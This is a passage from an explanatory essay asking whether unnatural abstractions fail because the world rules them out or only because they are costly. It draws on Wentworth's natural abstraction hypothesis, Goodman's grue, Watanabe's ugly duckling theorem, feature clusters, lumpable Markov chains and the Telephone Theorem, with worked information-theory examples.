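# Unnatural abstractions: whether the world rules them out or only makes them costly

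## What an unnatural abstraction is and what is being asked

An abstraction is a summary that keeps some of the information in a system and discards the rest. For example, the temperature of a litre of air tracks the average energy of the molecules' motion but leaves out each molecule's position and direction. More precisely, an abstraction is a function of the low-level state, which is the full detailed description of a system, such as the position and velocity of every particle. The summary doesn't have to be useful. "Green if someone examines it before 2030, otherwise blue" sorts objects just as definitely as "green" does, though nobody needs to sort them that way. An unnatural abstraction is one that somebody can define but that matches no cluster of similar things, no lasting quantity and no widely shared information in the world. People who study such abstractions disagree about why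 they fail. The way the world is organised may rule them out, or they may only take too many resources to use.

### Levels of description

*Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) describes a computer at several levels of detail, extending an example from John Wentworth, an independent researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want). In the most detailed description, a running computer is a vast number of electrons moving through chips, which is far too complicated to work with. An engineer can keep only the voltages at various points and still predict what the machine will do almost as well. The engineer can then ignore the exact voltages and treat the chip as a circuit of logic gates, which take in ones and zeros and output a one or a zero. A NAND gate, for example, outputs 0 when both its inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. Each step merges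 many states into one. *What is Abstraction?* (Wentworth, 2019) notes that 0.01 volts and 0.02 volts both count as a logical zero. Even a good abstraction has an error rate, because noise in the wires occasionally produces a wrong output, as Wentworth also notes.

This works because many details don't matter at a distance. Someone who types "4+3" needs to know which numbers went into the circuit and which came out. Wentworth (2020) points out in *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* that the exact voltages in the arithmetic circuitry don't matter more than a few microns away. An astronomer who plots the path of the sun can likewise treat other stars as points, because at that range only a star's total mass and the location of its centre of mass matter. The distance can be in space, in time or in steps along a chain of causes.

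Abstractions are parts of a world model, which is whatever a person, animal or machine uses internally to predict its surroundings. World models can be very small. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), a podcast interview, Wentworth described how the bacterium *E. coli* finds sugar. The cell attaches phosphate groups to a sensor molecule on its surface when it meets sugar, and removes them at a regular rate. If the sugar level stays high without rising further, the number of phosphate groups drifts back to a baseline. That number therefore represents, inside the cell, whether sugar is becoming more or less plentiful along its path. When the concentration rises, the cell keeps swimming. When it falls, the cell stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction.

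### Measuring what a summary keeps

Information theory supplies the units. The entropy of a variable is the average uncertainty about it, in bits. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, since a guess of "heads" is usually right. Mutual information is the number of bits of uncertainty about one variable that disappear when one learns another:

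I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Suppose a fair coin lands out of sight and a friend who gets one toss in ten wrong calls out the result. The listener is now as uncertain as about the nine-in-ten coin, so the call carried 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits about the toss.

An abstraction can keep a lot of information and still be useless for a given question. Suppose we toss two fair coins and treat the pair as the low-level state, which has an entropy of 2 bits. The number of heads is an abstraction that keeps 1.5 of those bits, and whether the coins match is one that keeps 1 bit. Only the number of heads helps someone betting on the first coin, because it carries half a bit about that coin, while whether the coins match carries none.

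That raises the question of which questions should count. Wentworth saw early on that one could cheat by taking an arbitrary summary, listing exactly the questions it happens to answer, and declaring it a good abstraction for those. He therefore looked for large sets of questions about a system that all need roughly the same information. For example, a few measurements of a gas in a box are enough to answer almost any later question about its large-scale behaviour. He argued that which questions need the same information depends on the system, regardless of who is asking.

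### The hypothesis

*Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) turned this thought into a conjecture about the world and about minds. The first part is that "our physical world abstracts well", meaning that for most systems, the information relevant far away takes far fewer numbers to write down than the system itself does, and these summaries are exactly the objects and concepts that people ordinarily use. The second part is that a wide variety of minds will learn approximately the same abstractions. A natural abstraction is then one that we would expect many different kinds of mind to learn and use in the same environment.

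He divided the conjecture into three parts:

- *Abstractability*: for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system holds everything relevant at a distance.
- *Human-compatibility*: these summaries are the abstractions of everyday human thought and language.
- *Convergence*: a wide variety of minds learn and use approximately the same summaries.

Wentworth regarded abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical claims and hoped to prove theorems about convergence. His examples come largely from mechanics. A gear contains a huge number of atoms, but predicting the gearbox's behavior requires only one number from it, the gear's angle of rotation. Many variables could conceivably affect a sled's speed, from the shape of the hill to the phase of the moon, but experimenters get consistent results by controlling perhaps a dozen.

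Chan, Lang and Jenner use the example of a mouse fleeing from a cat to explain why different minds might settle on the same summaries. The movements of the cat's individual hairs have no effect on the mouse that the mouse could predict, because noise soon washes out such details. The cat's position and direction do have stable effects, and they would matter even to a creature with quite different aims from the mouse's. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth added an argument from language. Babies grasp what "apple" means after one or two examples, although the number of ways to sort pictures into apples and everything else is astronomically large, so they must already have some idea of what sorts of things words refer to. This is good evidence that humans share a narrow set of candidate concepts, but weaker evidence that those concepts come from the world, since babies also have similar brains.

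Wentworth granted that, even under the hypothesis, some human concepts may match nothing natural. He suggested that one sign of this is that people using the same word keep getting confused, because no two of them have quite the same concept. He did not think the old classification of whales as fish was an example, because whales are at the edge of the fish cluster by body shape and in the mammal cluster by descent, and both clusters are real. An abstraction also isn't unnatural just because some people lack it, as someone who has never seen snow lacks the concept "snow".

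### A claim about minds and a claim about mathematics

Wentworth's formulation joins two ideas that Chan, Lang and Jenner separated. Their universality hypothesis is that many minds learn similar abstractions. Their redundant information hypothesis is a mathematical claim that natural abstractions are functions of information that many different parts of a system each contain. Either could be true without the other, since minds might well converge on abstractions that this mathematics fails to describe, and the mathematics might pick out a definite set of summaries that few minds learn.

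They break the claim about minds down further, supposing that most minds learn subsets of one fairly small body of information. For example, people who look at a turning gear may track its angle, speed, mass or temperature, but none tracks the thermal motion of a particular atom inside it.

Another subclaim is that the abstractions in use are roughly discrete. Let ω be the gear's speed of rotation and T its temperature. For any numbers a and b, aω + bT is also a function of the gear's state, and varying a and b smoothly gives a continuous family of such functions. If the subclaim is right, minds use ω and T but not the blends. Without gaps between the natural abstractions and their neighbours, "unnatural" would only be a matter of degree, and two minds could hold concepts that were close but never quite the same.

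They add that any general-purpose mind can learn any natural abstraction once it becomes relevant, much as a newcomer to a cold country learns "snow" from a few examples. They caution that a bigger mind may track things in more detail than a human brain can hold. Finally, they claim that both people and machine-learning systems use natural abstractions.

The claim about mathematics also starts from the gear. An observer can estimate its speed of rotation from the average motion of the atoms in any small patch of metal and the patch's distance from the axle. The speed of rotation is therefore redundant information, unlike the velocity of a single atom, which nobody can work out from a patch on the far side of the gear. On this account, most information in the universe is not redundant, because influences travel locally and pick up noise at every step. But redundancy alone does not make an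 abstraction natural. Any patch of the gear also yields aω + bT, which is as redundant as ω and T, but nobody would call it a natural quantity.

In 2023, Chan, Lang and Jenner knew of no theorem that implied universality in any form, and of none that showed discreteness. They thought examples and intuition supported most of the subclaims better than the existing theorems did. They wrote out formal proofs for two theorems. One concerns what information survives over long distances, and the other concerns what mathematical form a system's probabilities mostly take if a short summary of the system exists.

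### Harwood's question

Unnatural abstractions are easy to produce. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, gave an example that philosophers discuss, the object made up of a random bit of Jupiter, a random bit of Mars and a random bit of Wentworth's hat. An observer who knows where the bit of hat is learns nothing about the bit of Jupiter, so grouping them saves no effort. A reader commenting on *What is Abstraction?* invented the word "ana" for DNA sequences whose MD5 hash is a prime number. MD5 is a standard procedure that turns any text into a scrambled number of fixed length. Whether a sequence is ana is a fact that a laboratory could check, but it would interest only people who had already decided to care about it.

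In *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024), Alfred Harwood went further and doubted that natural abstractions deserve their name. He argued that when two minds share abstractions, it is almost entirely because they have similar senses, surroundings, constraints and goals. Wentworth objected in the comments that minds with different goals and constraints should still converge if they are capable enough across a wide range of tasks. Harwood then granted that one can presumably define unnatural abstractions and asked what exactly is wrong with them. Are they "just in practice not useful", or is the universe such that it is "~impossible" (nearly impossible) "to model the world using unnatural abstractions"? Wentworth's answer was mainly about cost, but the question is broader, because "impossible" can mean at least four things here.

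An abstraction might fail because no such function exists. For example, a rule that assigns a pressure to a gas in exactly those states to which it assigns no pressure contradicts itself. This impossibility is logical, so neither different physics nor a faster computer would remove it. Neither "Ana" nor the piece of Jupiter with its piece of hat is impossible in this way.

A well-defined abstraction can still track something that the world does not preserve or transmit. One example is the exact position of a billiard ball some minutes ago. If each collision roughly doubles an error, as Wentworth estimated on AXRP, then an error of one nanometre exceeds three centimetres after 25 collisions. Measurements that an observer makes of the table now with a ruler have almost no mutual information with the fine detail of that old position, and the observer cannot recover the missing information by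 reasoning. "Impossible" here means that the information is out of reach for that observer. If the laws of motion are deterministic, a being that knew the present state of every particle exactly could in principle run them backwards to find the old position.

A summary can contain all the information and still take too much computation to use. Chan, Lang and Jenner give the example of a one-way permutation, a reversible scrambling that is easy to perform but infeasible to undo. Measured by mutual information, the scrambled version of a message contains the whole message, but someone who has only that version cannot read it. When a reader of *What is Abstraction?* asked whether an encrypted summary would still count as an abstraction, Wentworth replied that his posts in effect assumed unlimited computing power, and that he expected a theory with limits on computation to exclude summaries that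 were scrambled badly enough. "Impossible" in this sense means impossible with the available time and machinery, so what counts as impossible changes as the machinery improves.

Finally, an abstraction may exist, last and require few resources, yet be used by only one mind. A laboratory that cared about ana DNA could sequence a sample, compute the hash and test whether it is prime. The concept would serve that laboratory well even if every other laboratory ignored it. But claiming that no other mind could acquire an abstraction is much stronger than claiming that no other existing mind has it. Honeybees give a reason to be careful about the stronger claim. As Harwood observes, people needed years of study to understand the dances bees use to tell each other where the flowers are, but they eventually succeeded.

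Harwood's two options do not correspond exactly to these four. "Not useful in practice" covers both an abstraction that requires too many resources and one that requires few but answers no question anybody has. "Impossible to model the world" most naturally describes lost information, though it might also describe resource requirements that grow fast enough.

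## Why any grouping of things can be defined

An abstraction can be defined as long as it isn't contradictory. Any consistent way of sorting things into two groups is a function of the low-level state, however odd the sorting looks. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman undermined the idea that odd sortings are second-rate because they have to be built out of ordinary categories. He did this with two invented colour words, "grue" and "bleen".

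### Grue and bleen

Goodman's definitions use an unspecified time t. With the start of 2030 in its place, they come to this:

- A thing is *grue* if someone examines it before 2030 and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue.
- A thing is *bleen* if someone examines it before 2030 and it is blue, or if nobody does and it is green.

Goodman later pointed out that nothing has to change colour to stay grue. An emerald that stays underground until 2031 is grue only if it was blue all along.

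Suppose every emerald anyone has examined so far is green. Then every one of them is also grue. The argument "all the emeralds we have examined are green, so all emeralds are green" has exactly the same form as "all the emeralds we have examined are grue, so all emeralds are grue". Yet the two conclusions conflict over every emerald that nobody examines before 2030, which would be green according to the first and blue according to the second. Nobody accepts the argument about grue, but it's hard to say what is wrong with it.

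One might complain that the definition of "grue" mentions a date, while "green" is simple. But that depends on which words a speaker starts with. Imagine people who grow up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic colour words. To explain "green" to them, we would have to say that a thing is green if someone examines it before 2030 and it is grue, or if nobody does and it is bleen. For these people it is "green" that mentions a date. The table covers everything that is either green or blue:

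| | Someone examines it before 2030 | Nobody examines it before 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| **Green** | grue | bleen |
| **Blue** | bleen | grue |

Each pair of words can be defined from the other in the same number of steps, so neither pair is logically more basic. A shorter definition doesn't indicate a better category unless we have a reason to prefer one starting vocabulary.

Green and grue do differ, but the difference lies outside their definitions. *Gruesome Counterfactuals* (Jared Warren, 2021) describes a popular answer to Goodman's puzzle, which is that an emerald observed to be green would still have been green if nobody had observed it, but would not have been grue. This seems right, because looking at an emerald doesn't alter the crystal. A speaker of the grue language could still insist that the unobserved emerald would have stayed grue, and so would have been blue. To refute that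 speaker, we would need to appeal to how crystals absorb light, since the order in which words define one another wouldn't help.

Goodman made a related point with a graph in his essay *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, which appeared in French as *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (2020). An experimenter measures the volume of a material at several pressures, and the results fall on a straight line. If the next result falls on the line too, it resembles the earlier ones in that respect. But a result far above the line would also resemble them, since some curve passes through all the points, old and new. Goodman concluded that the future will resemble the past in some way, but this supports no prediction because he couldn't say which way.

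### The ugly duckling theorem

Counting shared properties doesn't favor ordinary categories if we include every property that anyone can define. The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved that, on such a count, two swans share no more properties than a swan and a duckling do. He named the result after Hans Christian Andersen's story of the ugly duckling.

The proof only requires counting. We can define a grouping of n distinct things by marking each one as in or out. There are two choices for each thing, so there are 2ⁿ possible groupings, including the one that contains everything and the one that contains nothing. If a grouping contains two particular things, a and b, their marks are fixed and each of the other n − 2 things can be in or out, so there are 2ⁿ⁻² such groupings. The count is the same for each of the other three cases, where a grouping contains a but not b, b but not a, or neither.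 Every pair therefore appears together in exactly a quarter of all groupings.

Two swans and a duckling form eight groupings, including the empty one. The two swans share two of these, the group of both swans and the group of all three birds. The first swan and the duckling also share two, the group of just those two and the group of all three. Every pair shares two groupings, so counting shared groupings gives no reason to put the swans together. Goodman gave the same count for any number of things, leaving out the empty grouping, and W. V. Quine likewise observed in *Natural Kinds* (1969) that any combination of things forms a set.

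A grouping in this proof is just a list, and one could object that a property is more than a list. Ben Blumson (2022), in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, therefore counts predicates instead. A predicate, such as "is white", is what remains of a sentence when we take out a name. Blumson treats two predicates as the same if each entails the other, so "is white" and "is not unwhite" don't count twice. He calls the most specific predicates atoms. The result of a die roll has six atoms, from "lands one" to "lands six". Every other predicate about the result joins some of the atoms with "or". For example, "lands on an even number" means "lands two or lands four or lands six".

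Six atoms yield 2⁶ = 64 predicates. A die that lands one satisfies the 32 whose list of atoms includes "lands one". If another die lands two, the dice share 16 predicates, and each satisfies 16 that the other does not. If we measure resemblance by dividing the number of shared predicates by the number that at least one die satisfies, the result is 16/48, or one third. It is also one third if the other die lands six, or for any other pair of different results. The same calculation applies to other kinds of things, so on this measure a raven is as similar to a writing desk as it is to a magpie.

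In reality, the number of possible predicates is infinite, so the fraction has no definite value. Blumson argues that infinity doesn't cause the problem, though philosophers often discuss it as if it did, because the absurd conclusion already follows for a die, where every number is finite. Some authors have come close to accepting the conclusion. Blumson quotes a book on biodiversity in which James Maclaurin and Kim Sterelny wrote that if every characteristic counts, a horse fly, a fruit fly and a bee are all equally similar. In *Epistemological Relativity*, Watanabe (1986) later proved a more general theorem that covers both the ugly duckling and grue. In his view, both are examples of the same kind of relativity, which comes from logic and language.

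### Dividing a grid

Even small collections allow a surprising number of groupings. Take a square grid with six rows and six columns and divide its 36 squares into two groups. If we mark each square black or white, there are 2³⁶ ways to do it. We should subtract the two that use only one colour, and halve the rest, because swapping black and white gives the same division. That leaves

(2³⁶ − 2) / 2 = 2³⁵ − 1 = 34,359,738,367.

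Looking at every division, at one per second, would take nearly 1,100 years. Only ten are made by a single straight cut along a grid line. Almost all the others look like random speckle.

For photographs the numbers are far bigger. A one-megabyte image file contains 8 million bits, so there are 2^8,000,000 possible files. There are 2^(2^8,000,000) ways to sort those files into "dog" and "not dog".

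Suppose a learner tries to work out from examples which squares of the grid are black, and treats every pattern as equally likely. After we reveal 35 of the squares, two patterns remain, one with the last square black and one with it white. The learner can only guess which is right, even if the first 35 squares were all black. Learning "dog" this way would take a label for every possible picture, so babies who pick up "apple" from one or two examples must be learning in some other way.

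### Equal weights

The theorem's odd consequence depends on assuming that every combination of properties is itself a property and that all properties count equally toward resemblance. It is not easy to avoid the consequence by dropping the first assumption.

Blumson tries several ways of limiting which predicates count. If we discard only the predicates that nothing satisfies, such as "is faster than the speed of light", any two different things still have a similarity of one third, because the discarded predicates were never counted in the comparison. If we keep only the atoms, each thing satisfies exactly one and different things share none, so their similarity is always zero.

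The philosopher David Armstrong took a position in between. He accepted properties formed with "and", provided that something has them, but rejected those formed with "not" or "or". Blumson, following John Bacon, argues that this view also implies that different things have no properties in common. Suppose that a ball is red and round, and that "red" and "round" are both properties. Then "red and round" is also a property. But "red" is logically equivalent to "red, or red and round", which joins two properties with "or". Armstrong can keep "red" only if "red" and "red and round" are the same property. The same argument applies to "round", so "red" and "round" are the same property too. Each thing therefore has only one property, so things that differ cannot share any.

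Blumson prefers to keep all the properties and give them unequal weights. He sets the weight of a property at 1 minus its "peculiarity", a number from 0 to 1. At first he lets peculiarity obey the laws of probability, so that for two properties that nothing can have at once, the peculiarity of "a or b" is the sum of the two separate values. This gives the wrong answer for colours. If red and yellow are equally peculiar, and orange and purple are too, then "red or orange" must be exactly as peculiar as "yellow or purple", although red things look much more like orange things than yellow things look like purple ones. He therefore requires only that

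p(a or b) ≥ p(a) + p(b)

when a and b exclude each other. Properties formed with "and" then weigh at least as much as their parts, and properties formed with "or" weigh no more than theirs.

This removes the paradox but barely restricts the weights. Blumson's condition allows weights that favour green over grue and weights that favour grue over green, because the inequality still holds if we exchange the two words throughout. The choice between them must therefore rest on something other than logic.

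Goodman thought that people's interests and circumstances determine which properties matter when they compare things. In his example of luggage at an airport check-in desk, a passer-by may notice the bags' shape, size and colour. The pilot is concerned with their weight, and a bag's owner with where it is going and whose name is on it. Which bags are most alike depends on who is comparing them and why. If only interests and circumstances mattered, an unnatural abstraction would just be one that suits nobody's current interests.

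### Clusters in a space of features

Another possibility is that the weights come partly from the things themselves. In *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky pictured this by giving each thing a position in a space with one dimension for each feature. He started with colours, written as amounts of red, green and blue. Blue is 0:0:5, blue-green is 0:3:2 and red is 5:0:0. The ordinary distance formula puts blue about 4.2 units from blue-green and 7.1 from red, which matches how similar the colours look. A robin is likewise a point in a space with dimensions for its tail colour, shape, top speed, DNA and anything else we could know about it.

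Real things don't spread out evenly in such a space. Robins and sparrows cluster together, ostriches and penguins lie further out, and the region between birds and whales is nearly empty. On the cluster account, a good category matches one of these clusters. Once we know an animal belongs to the bird cluster, we can guess many features we haven't checked. Most of the groupings Watanabe counted cut across the clusters, so they don't let us make such guesses.

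A small example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose things come in two equally common types, A and B, and each thing has a number of yes-or-no features. The typical value of every feature is "yes" for type A and "no" for type B. Given a thing's type, each feature independently has the typical value 90% of the time.

Knowing the type gives us 0.531 bits about any feature we choose, out of the 1 bit of uncertainty we started with. We learn the same amount about a coin toss from the friend who gets one toss in ten wrong.

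We can also sort the same things by whether their first two features differ, which is an equally definite abstraction. For either type, the features differ if exactly one of them is atypical, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. We therefore learn nothing about the type from whether they differ, and the third feature is still equally likely to be "yes" or "no". The abstraction keeps 0.68 bits of the low-level state and gives us 0 bits about the third feature.

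We can infer the type from the features alone. One feature gives 0.32 bits of information about another. Two features together give 0.41 bits about a third, because they usually agree, and when they do, one type is very likely. If we look at nine features and go with the majority, we get the type wrong less than once in a thousand times.

The clusters are also visible in the distances. If we measure 100 features, two things of the same type differ in 18 of them on average, and two things of different types differ in 82. Watanabe's theorem still holds. If we compared the things on every yes-or-no function of the 100 features, any two that differed at all would differ on exactly half of the functions. The clusters appear because we compare things only on the 100 features and ignore the vast number of combinations.

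The members of a cluster don't need to have any single feature in common. Only about one thing in 38,000 has the typical value for all 100 features. Goodman gave an example of things that are similar in pairs without all sharing a quality. One disc is half red and half blue, a second is half blue and half yellow, and a third is half yellow and half red. Any two discs share a colour, but no colour is on all three.

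In calculations posted for his essay on unnatural categories (2021), Zack Davis, who writes essays on categories and language, scores a category by its expected squared error. We guess the category's average value for every member, square each member's distance from that guess, and take the mean. In the two-type example, we count "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. If we don't know the type, our best guess for a feature is 0.5 and the error is 0.25. If we know the type, we guess 0.9 or 0.1 and the error falls to 0.09. If we know only whether the first two features differ, the error for the third stays at 0.25.

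### Who chooses the features?

A serious objection to the cluster account is that it may only move the problem from choosing groups to choosing features. To find a cluster of dogs, we have to measure things like fur, bark and DNA. We picked those features because we already knew what dogs are like, although we could have measured endless other things.

The two-type example supports the objection. Suppose an observer records only whether the first of the 100 features differs from the second, whether the third differs from the fourth, and so on. This gives 50 independent yes-or-no facts about each thing, and each fact is "yes" 18% of the time for both types. Any two things differ in about 15 of the 50 on average, whatever their types. These records contain no clusters, although the things themselves haven't changed.

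The best grouping can also depend on the scale of the measurements. For example, we might divide four planks into two groups so that the total squared error is as small as possible. The planks weigh 1 or 4 kilograms and are 1 or 2 metres long, with one plank for each combination. Dividing them by weight gives a total of 1 and dividing them by length gives 9, so weight is the better choice. If we write the lengths in decimetres, as 10 and 20, dividing by weight gives 100 and dividing by length still gives 9, so length is now the better choice, even though the planks are the same. Counting in bits avoids this difficulty, because mutual information is the same in metres and decimetres, but we still have to decide which variables to include.

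Defenders of clusters can distinguish this circularity from a harmless one. The average dog depends on which animals are dogs, and which animals are dogs depends on how close they are to the average dog. A standard clustering procedure handles this by alternating between updating the groups and updating their averages. For example, it might sort the numbers 1, 2, 3, 11, 12 and 13 into two groups, starting from the poor guess that their centres are 1 and 2. Only the number 1 is closest to the first centre, so the other five form a group with an average of 8.2. With centres at 1 and 8.2, the numbers 2 and 3 join the 1. The averages become 2 and 12, and the groups stop changing. The procedure can sometimes reach different results from different starting points. With the planks measured in metres, it may settle on either weight or length. Even so, the data usually allow only a few stable answers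 instead of a continuous range.

This resolves the circularity between a category and its members, but it doesn't address the choice of features. Defenders point out that real clusters tend to survive a change of features. Sorting animals by their genomes gives much the same group of dogs as sorting them by their faces, fur and calls. In the two-type example, two people who each look at nine features, with none in common, will disagree about a thing's type fewer than two times in a thousand. If the exact choice of features makes so little difference, we don't need to know about dogs to choose well.

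I think this is a good reply to someone who worries about fur versus DNA, but it can't be a complete one.

Clusters survive a change from one set of features that people normally measure to another, but not a change to an arbitrary set. A function picked at random from everything definable in terms of the 100 features would almost certainly come out "yes" for very nearly half of each type, and so be useless for telling the types apart. The argument therefore relies on the features being ordinary ones, and what makes a feature ordinary is what needed explaining.

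Davis (2021), in *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception*, accepts that minds with different values may be interested in different data. But he distinguishes caring about how well a model performs on that data from caring about features of the model itself. Goodman's pilot, for example, is interested in the weight of the bags and not their colour because of her job. But she can't make a 30-kilogram suitcase easier to lift by moving it into the category "light". She would only make her own predictions worse, or mislead whoever relied on her labels. On this view, interests affect which features matter, and the things themselves determine where the clusters lie among those features. The objection about choosing features still stands, but that choice doesn't let anyone draw the categories however they like.

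Prediction also gives some guidance about which features to record. An observer who records the 100 features directly will notice that any two of them agree 82% of the time, rather than the 50% expected by chance. The type explains this pattern, because the features are independent once the type is known. The observer could discover this without having a word for either type. An observer who records only the 50 differences finds no such pattern and can't use any of the records to predict another. This gives a reason to prefer the direct features without already having the categories A and B, though it still requires some raw variables to compare. In physics, the states of a system at different places and times are natural candidates, and one can ask how much of the information in one state is still present in another.

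## Which summaries last and which are washed out

A summary of a system's present state helps with prediction only if some of what it records still makes a difference later. Systems preserve some properties far better than others. A sealed, insulated flask of gas keeps its total energy for as long as the seal and insulation hold, but the position of any one molecule stops having predictable effects almost immediately. The strongest argument that the world itself makes unnatural abstractions fail rests on this difference. If the laws of motion scramble what an abstraction tracks, the abstraction stops being informative, regardless of what anyone wanted to use it for.

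### Closed coarse-grainings

Coarse-graining means grouping many low-level states together and tracking only the group. Suppose a cat lives in a house with four rooms. Rooms 1 and 2 are upstairs, on the east and west sides, and rooms 3 and 4 are below them. Each minute the cat stays where it is with probability 0.5, moves to the other room on the same floor with probability 0.4, and moves to each of the two rooms on the other floor with probability 0.05. Its movements form a Markov chain, which means the probabilities for its next room depend only on the room it is in now.

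A coarse-graining is closed if the present group alone determines the probabilities of the next group. In a Markov chain, this requires all states in a group to have the same total probability of moving to any given other group. The mathematicians John Kemeny and Laurie Snell called this property lumpability.

Tracking only the cat's floor gives a closed coarse-graining. From room 1, the cat is still upstairs a minute later with probability 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, and the probability is the same from room 2, so it doesn't matter which of the two rooms the cat was in. Tracking only the side of the house is also closed, but from room 1 or room 3 the cat is still on the east side a minute later with probability 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55, barely better than a coin toss.

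Now suppose room 1 is a study and the observer records only whether the cat is in it. The cat enters the study with probability 0.4 from room 2, and with probability 0.05 from room 3 or 4. Knowing only that the cat is not in the study therefore doesn't determine the probability of what happens next, so this coarse-graining is not closed. The cat's history now helps the observer predict its next move. A cat that has just left the study has a 33% chance of going straight back, because it is probably in room 2, compared with an average of 17% over all the times when the cat is out of the study.

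The table assumes the cat is equally likely to start in any room. The information column shows how much the current group reveals about the group one minute later.

| What the observer tracks | Groups | Closed? | Information | Correlation after one minute | Correlation after five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | {1,2} and {3,4} | yes | 0.531 bits | 0.8 | 0.33 |
| Side | {1,3} and {2,4} | yes | 0.007 bits | 0.1 | 0.00001 |
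| In the study or not | {1} and {2,3,4} | no | 0.074 bits | 0.33 | 0.11 |

For the floor and the side, the correlation between the current value and the value a minute later is the probability of staying in the same group minus the probability of leaving it. This is 0.8 for the floor and 0.1 for the side. The correlation shrinks by that factor every minute, so after five minutes it is 0.8⁵ = 0.33 for the floor and 0.1⁵ = 0.00001 for the side. Knowing the current floor still gives 0.079 bits of information about the floor five minutes later, while knowing the current side gives less than a ten-billionth of a bit about the later side.

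The cat's floor also predicts its next room almost as well as its exact room does. The exact room gives 0.539 bits of information about the next room, and the floor alone gives 0.531.

Being closed and being informative are different properties. The study record isn't closed, yet it stays informative for longer than the side of the house, because a cat in the study is upstairs. The study record is a blurred version of the floor, and knowing the exact room would be better. The exact room gives 0.175 bits about whether the cat will be in the study next, compared with 0.074 from the study record. The familiarity of a grouping doesn't matter either. Grouping the rooms at opposite corners, 1 with 4 and 2 with 3, gives exactly the same figures as grouping them by side, although "the east side" is an ordinary concept and "one of these two opposite corners" is not.

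The test does let through some abstractions that look unnatural. An observer could record the cat's floor correctly until midnight and swap "upstairs" and "downstairs" from then on, much like Goodman's "grue". At every moment this record contains the same information as the true floor, and anyone with a clock can predict it equally well. The cat's habits preserve that information whatever the labels are, so they don't rule out the switch at midnight.

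### The Telephone Theorem

Wentworth proved a general result, the Telephone Theorem, about what information survives along such chains. He named it after the party game in which players whisper a message down a line until little of it is left.

Suppose a message M₀ passes through stages M₁, M₂ and so on, where each stage depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. In a physical system, the stages might be snapshots at successive times or layers of matter at increasing distances from a source. According to the theorem, information about M₀ never increases from one stage to the next, so it approaches a limit, and whatever remains in the limit is carried by a quantity that the later stages pass on unchanged.

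The proof starts from an identity that holds for any two neighbouring stages:

I(M₀;Mₙ) = I(M₀;Mₙ₊₁) + I(M₀;Mₙ | Mₙ₊₁).

The last term is the extra information stage n gives about the start once stage n + 1 is known. This term can't be negative, so information about the start never increases from one stage to the next. That information can't fall below zero either, so it approaches a limit, and the loss at each step must approach zero.

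Suppose that the loss at some step is exactly zero. Then stage n adds nothing to stage n + 1, and stage n + 1 never added anything to stage n. The two stages must support the same conclusions about the start:

P(M₀ | Mₙ) = P(M₀ | Mₙ₊₁).

The conserved quantity, written fₙ(Mₙ), is the set of probabilities that someone who sees stage n should give to each possible starting message. It contains everything that stage n reveals about the start, and it equals fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁) when no information about the start is lost between the two stages. *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise* proves, for variables with finitely many values, that neighbouring stages hold equal information about the start exactly when matching functions of this kind exist. If the loss only approaches zero, the match need not be exact at any stage. *Natural Abstractions* proves that in this case the functions converge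 to a limiting quantity.

Shutting the door to the stairs in the cat's house gives an example of the theorem. Each minute, the cat now stays in its room with probability 0.6 or moves to the other room on its floor with probability 0.4. An observer who doesn't know where the cat started has 2 bits of uncertainty about the starting room. The cat's room after one minute gives 1.03 bits about where it started, and its room after five minutes gives 1 bit, to within a ten-millionth. The remaining bit identifies the starting floor. Someone who finds the cat upstairs an hour later can conclude that it started upstairs, with even odds on the two rooms there.

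The theorem still holds when players in a real game can ask each other to repeat a word, because a stage has to include everything through which the past affects the future. If the speaker still remembers the message, that memory is part of the stage, so repeating the message doesn't bring back lost information.

Sometimes a quantity is conserved only across many copies. In an example of Wentworth's, someone measures a piece of string, cuts two new pieces to the same length and throws the old one away, then does the same with each new piece. Suppose every cut adds an independent error of typically 1 millimetre. Errors accumulate along each line of descent, so after 100 generations a piece is typically 10 millimetres off. The typical error in the average length of all the pieces in a generation grows from 0.7 millimetres in the first generation towards 1 millimetre but never passes it, because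 later errors are spread over more pieces and largely cancel. Although no single piece preserves the original length, the average changes less and less with each generation and still carries information about the original.

### What survives in a gas

*Natural Abstractions* attributes most loss of information over distance to locality, noise and chaos. Influences pass from neighbor to neighbor, as with the turning gear, and pick up noise at every step. Chaos makes small unknowns grow quickly, so information can be lost even over short distances.

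Wentworth estimates that each collision between billiard balls roughly doubles an error, which removes one binary digit of accuracy, or about 0.3 decimal digits. Ten collisions therefore remove about three decimal digits. In ordinary air each molecule has several billion collisions a second, so even if each collision only doubled the error, someone who started with 100 correct decimal digits would lose them all within a tenth of a microsecond.

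Some quantities stay the same despite the collisions between molecules. When two molecules collide, one may gain energy, but the other loses the same amount, so the total energy of a gas in a sealed, insulated, rigid box stays constant for as long as the box lasts. The number of molecules and the volume stay constant too. These three quantities determine the gas's pressure and temperature, and thermometers in different corners of the box give the same reading. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates only lasting quantities like these.

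An abstraction that nobody uses, by contrast, is whether the number of molecules in the left half of the box is odd or even. The low-level state determines the answer, but every molecule that crosses the middle changes it, and in a litre of air this happens roughly 6 × 10²⁵ times a second. If the crossings are independent, the correlation between the old and new answers falls to e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00005, by the time the expected number of crossings reaches five. No choice of goals would make this fact worth recording, because it has no predictable consequences for anything else.

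This is the structural case at its strongest. Energy and the odd-or-even count are both exact functions of the same molecules, but the collisions preserve energy and destroy the count, regardless of who is watching.

### Searching for closed summaries

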